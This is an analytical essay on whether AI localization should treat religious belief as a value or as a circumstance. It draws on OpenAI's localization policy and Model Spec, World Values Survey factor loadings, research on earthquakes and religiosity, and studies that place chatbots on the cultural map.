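# Religious Belief in AI Localization: Value or Circumstance?

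## Localizing an AI system, and why religion is the difficult case

Localizing an AI system means adapting its behavior, as well as its language, to a country or community. Most of these systems are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A localized chatbot might quote prices in the local currency, draw on the national school curriculum and follow the country's law on what it may publish. Localization becomes an ethical matter when the chatbot also leans toward local opinion on marriage, authority or the end of life.

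Religion involves both kinds of change. A society's faith shows in its calendar and food, which a chatbot can respect with little burden on anyone. It also shows in what people believe about God, the soul and death, and in the conduct they think right as a result. A developer could count these convictions among the society's values, or among its circumstances, meaning the features of someone's situation that change what a fixed set of values recommends. A developer who takes the second view can claim to have adapted a system to a religious society without changing the system's ethics.

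### Two routes to a local system

Some localization only supplies information the user left out. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), a workshop paper on whose values AI should follow, gives the example of a user who asks whether a contract is enforceable without naming a country. The system has to assume some jurisdiction. If it assumes American law, that default is an accident of how developers trained and tested it. Kazeev and Phan think the system should infer the country from the user's location, language, or earlier messages, or, better, ask the user.

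A developer who wants different advice in different countries can go further and change the system's values, meaning the commitments about what is good, right or important that its answers express. One way to do this is post-training, which adjusts a finished model through further training. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI uses post-training for local markets because retraining a model from scratch would cost too much, and that the United Arab Emirates hopes its version will take a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

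The other route is to supply context, meaning information about the user's situation, without changing the system's principles. Suppose a system applies the principle that nobody should pursue a small pleasure by using up what others need to live. A homeowner in a rainy city, where the reservoirs overflow every winter, asks whether to keep a large lawn and water it all summer. The system doesn't object, because the lawn deprives nobody. When a homeowner in a desert city asks the same question, where the wells are dropping and some districts have running water for only a few hours a day, the system suggests plants that need very little water. The developer wrote the principle once, and the answers differ only because the system had different information about the water supply.

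The advice A depends on principles V and circumstances C, so A = f(V, C). Localizing a system by changing its principles alters V, while supplying context alters only C. Someone who sees only that A differs between two places cannot tell which input caused the difference. For example, two people who disagree about watering lawns may differ in how much they care about their neighbors, or they may care equally but have different water supplies.

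A children's story about honesty separates the two inputs in the same way. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (Vijay and Diaz, 2026) presents it as a template with alternative details. In one version, Mark stops at a coffee shop in Chicago after baseball practice and pays ten dollars for a sandwich. In the other, Biren stops at a tea shop in Bangalore after cricket practice and pays fifty rupees for a samosa. Each notices that he has received too much change and goes back to return it. The lesson is the same in both versions, though it could have differed, since Vijay and Diaz also list encoding particular values as a form of localized storytelling.

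Even uncontroversial context is hard to supply at the right level of detail. Participants in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) described how their users' languages differ between states and their dialects differ within a region. One system in the study, which writes lesson plans, offers several regional examples and lets the teacher choose.

Kazeev and Phan defend a version of the second route and try to mark its limits. They want every system to pursue competence while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful, and they call this the floor. They would let surface matters, including religious holidays and dietary defaults, vary freely by country. Recommendations could also vary on trade-offs such as individualism against collectivism, where no external benchmark makes one side correct. But a system could not adopt values that breach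 the floor, however many people hold them.

Religion does not fit into any one of these tiers. Kazeev and Phan treat the rejection of biological evolution as a conflict with the floor, and they list support for the death penalty for apostasy among the popular values that a system should not reproduce. Belief in life after death has no obvious place in the scheme. Kazeev and Phan would measure accuracy by calibration benchmarks and forecasting scores, neither of which can be used to assess that belief. Yet it is a belief about what happens to people, so it is also unlike a trade-off between economic growth and conservation.

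### OpenAI's statement of February 2026

OpenAI published its localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, on February 6, 2026. The company wrote that AI must speak local languages with local accents, respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values" to be locally relevant. Its program OpenAI for Countries offers governments an adapted version of a global model, because few countries can build a leading model themselves. A pilot in Estonia gives students a version of ChatGPT that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods.

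OpenAI also set limits. Some apply to every deployment, including a ban on using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. For products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, it also promises that a country's version may differ in wording and tone, but localization "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". Where a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

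The aim and the limit are easy to reconcile for the Estonian curriculum. They are harder to reconcile for values, because OpenAI does not explain how norms and values would affect an answer if only its language and tone may change. The company also does not mention religion. Suppose a student in a devout country asks a localized ChatGPT where her grandmother is, now that she has died. If "her soul is with God" belongs to the culture's norms and values, the localized system should reflect it. If it is a claim of fact, the student's country must not affect how prominent or certain the claim appears, and she should get the same substance as a student anywhere else.

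The limit on facts comes from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models. The October 2025 edition has a rule on taking an objective point of view that separates several kinds of question. The model should answer a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, with the position that has the strongest scientific support. It should chat about matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, and respect the user's preference. For most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should lay out laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The rule mentions religion only as a kind of tradition to present with context and respect. Under this rule, the model should answer the question about the grandmother with the evidence on death if it is read as factual, or with an account of what different traditions teach if it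 is read as moral or cultural.

The answer can also depend on who asks for a religious point of view. OpenAI ranks its instructions, and localization in ChatGPT may override only the lowest rank, the guidelines, unless legal compliance requires more. The objectivity rule is one rank higher, so localization normally cannot override it. A user can override it with an explicit request, for example by asking for an answer from within her own faith. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models also have broad latitude to set a viewpoint. OpenAI encourages them to honor its consumer commitments but does not require them to.

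OpenAI has revised the rulebook since the February statement. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list, for August 18, a clarification of how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which affects anyone who wants a model to reason from a religious claim. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on October 29 the company reorganized the whole document around five values. The first is doing what people actually intend, and the others are keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and open, preserving people's agency, and showing care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new edition keeps the rule on objectivity and adds a principle about following relevant social norms. Users and developers may still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because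 it guesses that the person wants to hear it. A chatbot that adopted a religious outlook because of a user's location would come close to breaking this rule. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found no change to the "red line principles", which contain the clause on localization.

### The World Values Survey and the cultural map

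How much any of this matters depends on how far societies differ over religion. A standard source on those differences is the World Values Survey, a nonprofit research network that has run representative national surveys in almost 100 countries since 1981. According to a World Values Survey brochure, researchers from each society direct the survey there, and the questionnaires draw on input from around the world. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers, along with those from a sister study in Europe, to draw the cultural map, which places countries along two dimensions. The vertical dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People toward the traditional end attach great importance to religion, defer more to authority, take more pride in their nation and reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. The horizontal dimension runs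 from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual freedom, tolerance and a say in public decisions first. Together the two dimensions account for more than 70 percent of the variation between countries on ten indicators, though those indicators don't cover every cultural difference. Countries have kept much the same relative positions in successive waves since the early 1980s, while populations that grow richer and better educated have tended to move toward secular-rational and self-expression values. The survey's organizers call this shift moral progress, a judgment that many people with traditional values would reject and that the survey answers alone cannot establish.

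### The argument for supplying religion as context

A survey records answers, and in the notation above an answer is an A. Two countries may stand far apart on the map because their people care about different things. They may also stand apart because their people care about much the same things and picture the world differently. The case for supplying religion as context relies on this second possibility, and it has five premises:

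1. Much of the measured gap between societies is a gap in religiosity, that is, in how religious people are as surveys measure it by belief, practice and stated importance.
2. Religious commitments are beliefs about how the world is.
3. The moral differences follow from those beliefs.
4. A developer can give a system the beliefs without making it endorse them.
5. Someone may legitimately choose which beliefs to supply.

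If all five hold, a developer can treat much of the religious divide like the difference between the rainy city and the desert one. For example, a family might have to decide whether to cremate a dead father, which is cheaper, or bury him. The system applies one principle, which is to spare the family needless expense without harming the dead man. If death ends all experience, cremation harms nobody and the family should save its money. If the soul survives and suffers when the body burns, the same principle favors burial. Psychologists would call the belief about the soul an informational assumption, meaning a belief about how the world works that a person relies on in reaching a moral judgment. It plays the same role here as the water level in the lawn example.

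The consequences depend on which premise fails. If the first fails because religiosity explains only a small part of the gap, the rest of the argument could be sound and still have little practical use. The size of the link also needs careful interpretation, because the traditional–secular axis is built partly from questions about religion.

The comparison with water rests on premises 2 and 3. A homeowner who says the wells are low is making a factual claim that a gauge can disprove. A believer who says God forbids cremation may also be making a factual claim, but she may be expressing loyalty to a community or a resolve to live in a certain way. If she is, a developer who classifies her statement as a circumstance has changed the system's values without acknowledging it. Even a sincere belief about the soul may not be the source of the moral view that accompanies it. One way to check is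 to ask whether the moral view would change if the belief were lost. A homeowner who learns that the wells have refilled can water her lawn again, but a man who stops believing in the soul may go on opposing cremation. Moral views can also influence factual beliefs. Kazeev and Phan cite research in which people conflate moral and factual claims and treat a claim as more probable when it suits their ideology.

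Premise 4 is ambiguous until we know what the developer gives the system. A *supplied premise* is a claim that the system is to reason from as if it were true, such as "the soul survives death and suffers if the body burns". A *belief report* is a claim about what people believe, such as "most users here believe that the soul survives death and suffers if the body burns". A *supplied norm* is a rule of conduct without the belief that justifies it, such as "recommend burial". A developer could write any of the three into a system's instructions with the same family in mind, but they raise different questions about its honesty. The belief report is true if most users do hold that belief, whatever happens after death, so a system can repeat it honestly. The supplied premise is true only if the soul does survive and suffer. Kazeev and Phan count a system as dishonest when, to win approval, it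 makes statements that are false by its own probability estimates. A chatbot that told the family in its own voice that their father would suffer might be doing that.

The remaining difficulty is choosing which beliefs to give the system. An engineer can measure a city's reservoir level and residents of every outlook can accept the reading, but no office has comparable standing to say what the city believes. The government, the clergy and the majority of survey respondents may each describe the city's faith differently, and any single account will misdescribe the unbelievers and religious minorities who live there and use the same chatbot. This problem arises when a ministry or a company supplies a user's belief on her behalf, possibly without her knowledge. It doesn't arise when she states her own belief, because she is the authority on what she believes.

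## How much of the traditional–secular axis is religion

The first premise of the argument for supplying religion as context is that much of the difference between societies is a difference in religiosity. The cultural map seems to support this, but its traditional–secular axis is based partly on questions about religion. To judge the premise, we need to know how much those questions contribute to the axis and whether they measure beliefs about the world.

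### Building the axis

In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, Inglehart and Welzel (2005) calculate the mean answer to each of ten questions for each of more than 200 national surveys in 78 societies. They then apply factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many answers that rise and fall together. If the countries where people call God very important are also the countries where people reject abortion and take great pride in their nation, they treat all three answers as signs of one dimension. They then use varimax rotation to turn the dimensions so that each question belongs as clearly as possible to one of them.

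Two dimensions emerged, each defined by five questions. The traditional–secular dimension explains 46 percent of the variation between countries in the ten answers, and the survival–self-expression dimension explains 25 percent. A question's loading is its correlation with the dimension. A loading of 1 would mean that a country's answer exactly determines its place on the dimension, and a loading of 0 that the two have no linear relation.

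The five traditional–secular questions appear below with Inglehart and Welzel's published loadings. The wording follows *Inglehart's values*, a short list of the survey items.

| Item | What people answer | Loading, countries | Loading, individuals | What the question is about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| God | How important God is in their life, from 1 to 10 | .91 | .70 | Importance |
| Qualities in children | Which qualities are especially important for children to learn | .88 | .61 | Importance |
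| Abortion | Whether it can always be justified, never, or something in between | .82 | .61 | Permissibility |
| National pride | How proud they are of their nationality | .81 | .60 | A feeling |
| Authority | Whether greater respect for authority would be good, bad or neither | .73 | .51 | Desirability |

For the item on children, people choose up to five qualities from a list. The index uses four of the listed qualities, setting religious faith and obedience against independence and determination, according to *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the variables. So only the item on God is wholly about religion, though the item on children is partly about it.

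Inglehart and Welzel remark that five questions about religion would have made an even tighter cluster for this axis, but they wanted a broad range of topics. Inglehart had earlier used 22 questions for the two dimensions. He and Welzel cut the number to ten because a country drops out of the analysis when a single answer is missing, and because they needed questions asked in the same format in all four waves since 1981. The shorter set places countries almost exactly where the longer one did, and the five-item axis correlates at .95 with an eleven-question version.

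The pattern is weaker among individuals. Inglehart and Welzel repeated the analysis on the answers of about 165,000 people, and every loading fell. They expected this, because random errors in single answers tend to cancel out in a national average. Some of the drop may also come from people who combine answers in ways the average hides, such as a devout woman who thinks abortion is sometimes justified. A developer who knows only that a user calls God very important can therefore predict the user's other answers less well than the country loadings suggest.

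### How far one answer moves a country

A loading isn't the weight that an answer carries in a country's score. We can approximate the weights by treating the axis as a single component made from its five items. The weight of each item is then its loading divided by the sum of all five squared loadings:

w = λ / (.91² + .88² + .82² + .81² + .73²) = λ / 3.46

For the question about God, this gives .91 / 3.46, or about 0.26. If a country's average answer moves by one standard deviation (a measure of how far countries typically lie from the overall average) and nothing else changes, the country moves about 0.26 along the axis.

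*Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) lists country scores from the surveys of 1999 to 2001, with higher numbers for more secular countries. The United States scored −0.53 and Sweden 1.60. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average American answer on God falls from 8 to 4 and that one standard deviation between countries is 2 points. The answer has fallen by two standard deviations, so the American score rises by about 0.53, to 0.00. That is just short of Spain, at 0.09, and a quarter of the way to Sweden.

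Suppose the other religious answer changes too, and the share of Americans who name religious faith as a quality for children drops from 50 percent to 10 percent. Suppose also that this shifts the index on children by half a standard deviation (these numbers are invented too). The index has a weight of 0.25, so the country moves another 0.13. The United States would then have lost much of its measured religiosity and covered about 30 percent of the distance. The rest would have to come from its answers on obedience, independence, abortion, the nation and authority.

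The exact share depends on the scoring method. A common alternative gives more weight to the items that follow the dimension most closely. Under that method, the God item would have a weight of about 0.37, and the first change alone would bring the United States level with Austria, at 0.22. Under either method, a country would still be far from Sweden if its other answers did not change.

In real countries, the other answers usually differ too. Inglehart and Welzel report that, across 65 societies, the share of people who say religion is very important in their lives correlates at .89 with the axis. Squaring that gives a shared variation of about 79 percent. This figure is partly inflated because a very similar question about God is part of the axis. Even so, religion accounts for perhaps a quarter to two-fifths of the axis by construction and much more by association. The premise that the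 measured gap is largely a gap in religiosity holds up if it means that religious and traditional countries are mostly the same countries. The correlation doesn't show whether a change in religion would change the other answers.

There are also clear exceptions. Inglehart and Welzel forecast how many people in each country would call religion very important in 2005, extrapolating from past answers where earlier surveys existed. They forecast 27 percent for Portugal and 35 percent for Greece, although Portugal's score of −0.89 on the axis was much more traditional than Greece's 0.73. Vietnam had scored −0.70, well toward the traditional end, but its forecast was only 13 percent. A developer who saw only the scores might conclude that Vietnam was much more religious than Italy, which had scored 0.18 but had a forecast of 32 percent.

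Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, found that members of different religions within a society differ much less in their values than societies do, so the axis does not simply separate one faith from another. They suggest that a religious tradition shapes a national culture, which schools and mass media then pass on to everyone. If so, a Catholic and a Protestant in the same country may give similar answers about authority without sharing the doctrines that once shaped those answers.

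### Existence, importance and permissibility

The case for treating religion as a circumstance depends on beliefs about how the world is, such as the belief that the soul survives death, but none of the five questions is about such a belief. Answers to "How important is God in your life?" don't show whether respondents believe God exists or what they think is right. Someone certain that God exists may still answer 2 because he never prays and his belief doesn't affect his daily life. Two people who both answer 10 may disagree about whether God permits divorce.

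Elsewhere in the survey, interviewers do ask whether people believe in God, life after death, heaven and hell. In the 96-country data set that the economist Jeanet Bentzen uses in *Acts of God?* (2018), 84 percent of respondents say they believe in God and 60 percent say they believe in life after death. The questions about heaven and hell aren't among the axis's five indicators, but according to Inglehart and Welzel, belief in heaven correlates with the axis at .88 across countries and belief in hell at .76. The correlations are weaker for rejection of suicide (.60) and rejection of divorce (.56). A developer who wants to know what people in a country believe about death can find relevant answers in the survey, but shouldn't infer them from the country's place on the map.

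How we classify the God question affects the whole argument. Bentzen treats the answer as a measure of how strongly a person believes, whereas yes-or-no questions show only whether they believe. On that reading, someone who answers 10 holds the same belief as someone who answers 6, but more strongly. But people can also interpret the question as being about how much priority they give God alongside family, work and money. If they do, the God question, which has the highest loading on the axis, measures a value because it records what they consider important.

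Most answers about how important God is probably reflect both belief and value. Few people would give a central place in their lives to a being they thought imaginary, so a high rating usually implies that the person believes God exists and cares about God. In the notation A = f(V, C), where advice depends on values and circumstances, a difference between two countries' ratings could come from V, C or both. If a developer tells a system only that most people in a country call God very important, the system still has no information about whether they believe the soul suffers when the body burns, which was the belief that changed the advice on cremation.

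### Comparing answers across countries

All this assumes that a 10 means roughly the same thing in every country. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance. It requires that the questions relate to the underlying dimension in the same way everywhere, and that people at the same point on the dimension give the same answers whatever their country. If answers to the God question correlate strongly with traditional values in Poland but hardly at all in Japan, a difference between the Polish and Japanese averages is hard to interpret.

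The political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested for this property in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016). They concluded that the value scales built from the survey don't meet the standard across the full range of countries. Welzel and colleagues replied in *Non-invariance?* (2021) that critics overstate the problem and mistake its cause. When nearly everyone in a country picks the top or bottom of a scale, such as 10 on the question about God, the answers hardly vary, so they can't correlate strongly with anything, even if everyone understood the question perfectly. A test would then show a difference in how the items correlate when the country differs only in its average. They also argued that the scales still predict other national characteristics as they should.

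Real averages are extreme enough for this to matter. Inglehart and Welzel's *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010) reports that the share of people who call God very important ranges from 98 percent in some countries to 3 percent in others. The paper defends national averages partly by showing that they are stable. Countries' scores on the traditional–secular axis correlate at .92 from one wave of the survey to the next. In 22 societies, the share of people who never or practically never attend religious services differs by an average of only 3.5 percentage points between this survey and a separate European one.

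Because the averages are stable, they can't be mostly noise. Stability is weaker evidence that people in different countries understand a question alike, because someone who misreads a question may misread it the same way every time. Inglehart and Welzel also reply that specific religious beliefs vary immensely, but people for whom religion is important differ from people for whom it isn't in consistent ways around the world. That is a good reason to ask about importance when comparing countries. But the question works across countries because it leaves out what people believe, which makes it less useful to anyone who wants to supply beliefs as context.

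The question about God's importance works less well where the word "God" doesn't fit local religion. Many Buddhist traditions have no creator at their center, and much religious practice in societies with a Confucian heritage concerns ancestors and ritual. Suppose a woman in Kyoto puts rice on the family altar every morning, consults a temple about the date of a funeral and has never thought she had a relationship with God. She might rate God's importance in her life at 2 out of 10. She might also leave "religious faith" off her list of qualities for children and choose perseverance. She would then count as secular on two of the five items. Translators into Chinese also have to choose between a word that suggests the Christian God and a word for gods and spirits generally, and their choice may change the answers.

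The scores of East Asian countries are consistent with this problem. Inglehart and Welzel calculated how far each cultural zone's score departs from what its income, industrial workforce and years of communist rule would predict. The Confucian zone scored 1.25 points more secular than predicted, the largest departure of any zone. East Asians may be less religious, or the questions may miss part of the religion they practice, and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

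Changing the survey questions can itself change a country's position on the axis. The blog post *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the map with another statistical method. Its traditional–secular measure uses three questions on authority and national pride and three on religious importance, belief and practice. The general layout resembled the original map, but some countries changed position considerably. The analysis is informal, and it changed the method and the questions together, so it can't show how much of the movement came from either.

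Bentzen takes a more cautious approach. Because measures of religiosity may not be comparable across countries, she compares people only with others in the same country. She can do this because religiosity varies a great deal within countries. In the survey data, 2 percent of people in Shanghai profess a belief in God, compared with 60 percent in the Chinese province of Fujian. Comparing people only within countries limits what her results can show about the map, which exists to compare countries, but it gives her a sounder basis for studying what makes people religious.

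### Insecurity as a cause of religiosity

So far, "circumstance" has meant an input, a fact that changes what a fixed set of values recommends. The word can also mean a cause, as when someone says a society is religious "because of its circumstances", usually meaning that poverty, danger or history made it so. If that is right, religion may look like one more local condition, and a developer might feel entitled to treat it as one.

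The best-known version of this idea is Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart's existential security thesis. Thinkers from Auguste Comte to Sigmund Freud had predicted that religion would fade as societies industrialized. In *Sacred and Secular* (2004), Norris and Inglehart accept that religion has not disappeared and update the old thesis, arguing that religion weakens as people feel safer. People who grow up with hunger, disease or violence need the reassurance of religion more than people who can take survival for granted.

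The thesis competes with the view that science and education cause religion to decline. The two usually predict the same thing, because richer countries also have more schools, but their predictions differed when communism collapsed. Inglehart and Welzel observe that after 1989 people in the Soviet successor states remained as educated as before and scientific knowledge continued to grow, but living standards fell sharply and life expectancy stagnated or fell. If knowledge alone mattered, these societies should have continued to modernize. Inglehart and Welzel report that most of them instead stalled or moved back toward traditional and survival values, as the security explanation predicts. However, communist governments had discouraged religion, so some people may have professed their faith more openly in the 1990s because they were free to, rather than because they were less secure.

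Wealth, a rough measure of security, is a poor predictor of traditional–secular scores. In Inglehart and Welzel's analysis of 64 countries, income per person explains only 14 percent of the variation in these scores, compared with 60 percent for survival–self-expression scores. Adding the share of workers in industry raises the explained variation in traditional–secular scores from 14 to 45 percent, and also adding years of communist rule raises it to 63 percent. A country's cultural zone, which largely reflects its historical religion, explains 59 percent by itself. These figures overlap, since the zones also differ in wealth, and income misses much of what makes people feel safe. Even so, much of the variation is left for history to explain. The United States is rich and fairly traditional, while several countries that became poor after communism are among the most secular in the survey.

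In *Religion's Sudden Decline* (2021), Inglehart reported that since about 2007 religion had declined in most of the countries he studied. He attributed this to changing moral norms as well as to security. When many children died young, societies depended on norms that encouraged large families, and religions upheld those norms by condemning abortion, divorce and homosexuality. As child mortality fell, the norms lost their purpose and younger people turned away from the institutions that defended them. On this account, moral change can precede and weaken religious belief, whereas the argument for supplying context assumes the reverse order.

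National averages can't establish cause, because countries differ in too many ways at once. Natural disasters come closer to an experiment. Bentzen combined the World Values Survey and its European sister study with maps of earthquake risk. For about 212,000 respondents in 914 districts of 85 countries, she measured how far each district lies from the nearest high-risk zone. She then compared respondents' answers to six questions about religion, including the importance of God, belief in God, belief in life after death and attendance at services. She compared people within the same country and year and adjusted for age, sex, marital status and geography.

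People living closer to zones of high earthquake risk were more religious on all six measures. On a combined scale that excludes attendance, religiosity was about 6 percentage points higher among people living 1,000 kilometers closer, roughly the difference between Canada and Chile. Belief in life after death was 11.5 points higher and belief in God 3.5 points higher, though Bentzen regards the effects on the different measures as statistically similar. Earthquake risk is therefore associated with more belief in God and an afterlife, as well as with God being more important in people's lives.

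Several further results favor a psychological explanation that Bentzen calls religious coping, in which people turn to religion to bear or make sense of events they can't control. The pattern remained when she left out the districts inside the high-risk zones, where earthquakes do the most damage. The risk of tropical storms, which forecasters can see coming, had no effect. In districts surveyed more than once, religiosity rose after a recent earthquake, while future earthquakes made no difference. Personal belief increased but churchgoing did not, so people weren't simply going to church for food or shelter. The Church Times, reporting on the version that *The Economic Journal* published in 2019, puts the rise at 7.6 percent and says the effect lasts six to twelve years.

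Earthquake risk mostly deepened the religion of people who were already religious and made few converts. Buddhists showed no significant effect, though the sample included only about 1,000 of them and the questions may not have suited them. Bentzen also can't fully rule out migration or mutual insurance among believers as explanations. The differences between districts are only a few percentage points, much smaller than the gap between countries where 98 percent of people call God very important and countries where 3 percent do.

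*In crisis, we pray* (Bentzen, 2021) uses daily and weekly data on Google searches in 107 countries to study the pandemic, a shock that reached nearly everyone at once. In the early months of 2020, searches for prayer rose by 30 percent as a share of all searches, to the highest level on record. Bentzen roughly estimated from this that by April 1 more than half the world's population had prayed for the pandemic to end. The searches are direct evidence of interest in prayer, but the estimate of how many people prayed needs further assumptions, and neither figure shows what anyone believed about God.

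An earlier version of the study (2020), which put the rise in prayer searches at 50 percent, found it at every level of income and insecurity, but not in the least religious tenth of countries. This fits the earthquake results. Fear seems to send people to a religion that is already available to them, but it may not create religion where few people have one.

### Whether a cause makes a belief an input

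Suppose the coping account is right, and a woman who lived through an earthquake now believes that her dead brother is with God and that she owes God obedience. The earthquake helps explain both convictions, but the first is about what happened to her brother and the second is about what she ought to do. A developer can't tell from the cause which is a belief and which is a value, or whether she would separate them that way herself.

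The earthquake risk is itself a circumstance. A system that knows about it should tell her to fix the bookcase to the wall, and would tell a man in a safe district that he doesn't need to. Both answers apply the same principle of avoiding harm with reasonable effort. But no principle about harm or effort leads from earthquake risk to burying her brother instead of cremating him. The developer has to add the belief about the soul to get that advice. Explaining why she holds the belief doesn't show whether the system should treat it as a fact.

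The causal argument also applies to too much. Inglehart and Welzel explain secular and liberal values in the same way as religious ones. They say people value tolerance and individual choice more when they can take survival for granted. If a commitment counted as a circumstance because living conditions caused it, a Swede's support for same-sex marriage would be a circumstance too. Every value with a social history would move from V to C, and a developer could no longer promise to adapt the circumstances and leave the values alone.

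The cause of a belief can also be evidence about whether it is true. If a homeowner believes the wells are low because a gauge reads low, and the gauge reads low because the wells are low, the cause of his belief is a reason to trust it. An earthquake makes belief in life after death more common but isn't evidence of life after death, so the security thesis gives a developer no reason to treat the belief as information about the world. That doesn't make the belief false, and a believer may say that danger made her notice something she had ignored. Whether people should bear the burdens of beliefs they never chose is a separate question, one of justice.

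The cause of a person's religious belief can also be long gone by the time they consult a chatbot. Bentzen studied the children of immigrants and found that those whose parents came from countries with high earthquake risk were more religious than those whose parents came from safer countries, even when she compared people living in the same country. These children grew up away from the danger and apparently took on their parents' faith along with the rest of the family's culture. A developer could not tell from their present surroundings why they believe, or predict that they will stop.

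## What surveys of AI models show about religion

Researchers can also give a chatbot survey questions and plot its answers on the cultural map beside country averages. Chatbots usually land closer to secular countries than to religious ones. This might be because a chatbot applies different values from those of a religious society, or because it hasn't been given the beliefs that people in that society reason from. The argument for supplying religion as context depends on missing beliefs being a large part of the explanation, and we can't tell from existing studies whether they are.

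### Chatbots on the cultural map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024) compared the answers of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with nationally representative survey data. All five models gave answers resembling those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The study is the best-known early comparison, but it is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since replaced the models.

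Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country. This brought the answers of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o closer to the survey data for 71 to 81 percent of countries and territories. These figures don't show how much closer the answers came, and the prompt didn't help for the rest.

In June 2026, The Economist gave the World Values Survey questionnaire to 25 newer models from American, Chinese and European companies. The Italian news site Il Post, in *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), reports that the models were often more secular than the average respondent in every country surveyed. All but one put self-expression ahead of survival, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went further than even Sweden. The exception was Talkie, whose developers trained it on texts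 published before 1931. Its answers were more conservative and less secular, but still less traditional than those of Latin American and African countries. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, a Czech report on the same test, adds that the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country, and that DeepSeek was the most secular model.

Talkie suggests that training texts affect a model's position, and Il Post also points to post-training. The resulting model can differ from what its developer says it intended. The far-right social network Gab presents its model Arya as built on Christian values, but Il Post reports that Arya often favors progressive positions and that Grok, which is not presented that way, was more conservative.

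Some of the models' apparent secularity may come from the questions. "How important is God in your life?" makes sense for a person, but a chatbot has no life in which God could be important. It might reasonably answer 1, the lowest rating, and still advise a grieving widow to talk to her priest. The question about national pride has a similar problem, since a chatbot has no nationality. Because the God question has the highest loading on the traditional–secular axis, a chatbot that answers it literally will look very secular whatever advice it gives religious users.

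Newstream describes DeepSeek as the most secular model on the map, but Il Post reports that DeepSeek V3.2 was unusually conservative on abortion, same-sex marriage and gun control. The reports may concern different versions of the model or different questions. If they concern the same version, its place on the map doesn't reliably indicate its moral views.

### One question about God in three countries

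Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, avoided part of this problem by asking models to answer for particular kinds of people. They used only the question about God's importance, because answers differ so much between countries. The average is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. In China, 52 percent of respondents choose 1, and in the United States, 39 percent choose 10.

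Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three models that anyone can download: Gemma3-12B from Google in the United States, Bielik-11B from a Polish group called SpeakLeash, and Qwen3-4B from Alibaba in China. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which is missing from the latest wave of the survey. Each model answered as 63 personas, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. It answered 100 times for each persona, so that they could compare the spread of its answers with the spread among real people of that kind.

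Their measure of the difference is the normalized Wasserstein distance. Imagine every answer as a counter on a board with squares numbered from 1 to 10. The distance is the smallest average number of squares that the model's counters must move to reproduce the people's answers, divided by 9, the longest possible move. A distance of 0 means that the two spreads are identical. A distance of 1 means that all the people are at one end of the scale and all the model's answers are at the other. As a formula:

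Ŵ = (1/9) × Σ |F(k) − G(k)|, for k from 1 to 9

F(k) is the share of people who answer k or lower, and G(k) is the share of the model's answers that are k or lower.

Suppose five people answer 1, another five answer 10, and the model answers 6 all ten times. To match the people, five of the model's answers must move down five points and five must move up four, which makes 45 points in total, or 4.5 per answer. Dividing by 9 gives a distance of 0.5. The averages are almost the same, at 5.5 and 6, so comparing them would have made the model look accurate even though it matched nobody's answer.

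Bielik made this kind of error for American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education. In that group, 37 percent chose 10, but 5 made up 90 percent of Bielik's answers for them. The distance was 0.365.

The averages for each model and country were as follows, with lower numbers indicating a closer match.

| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
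| Gemma (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

No model did best on the country where its developers work. Qwen did worst on Chinese personas, and its score of 0.436 means its answers were about 3.9 points off on the ten-point scale. It mostly answered 7 or 8 for them, as if Chinese people were as religious as Americans.

The low scores for China are less impressive than they look. Czolgowski and Iyasele point out that answers bunched at one end of a scale are easier to match than answers spread across it. A model that always answered 1 for Chinese people would be off by an average of 1.8 points and score 0.20. Gemma's score is about the same and Bielik's is only slightly better, so neither score requires more than a crude generalization that Chinese people aren't religious.

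Gemma's result also conflicts with another part of the paper. Czolgowski and Iyasele say Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country. But a Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the difference between the two averages, so if Gemma had answered 7 for people who average 2.8, its score would have been at least 4.2 / 9, or about 0.47. For the Chinese personas, either the description or the score of 0.199 must be wrong.

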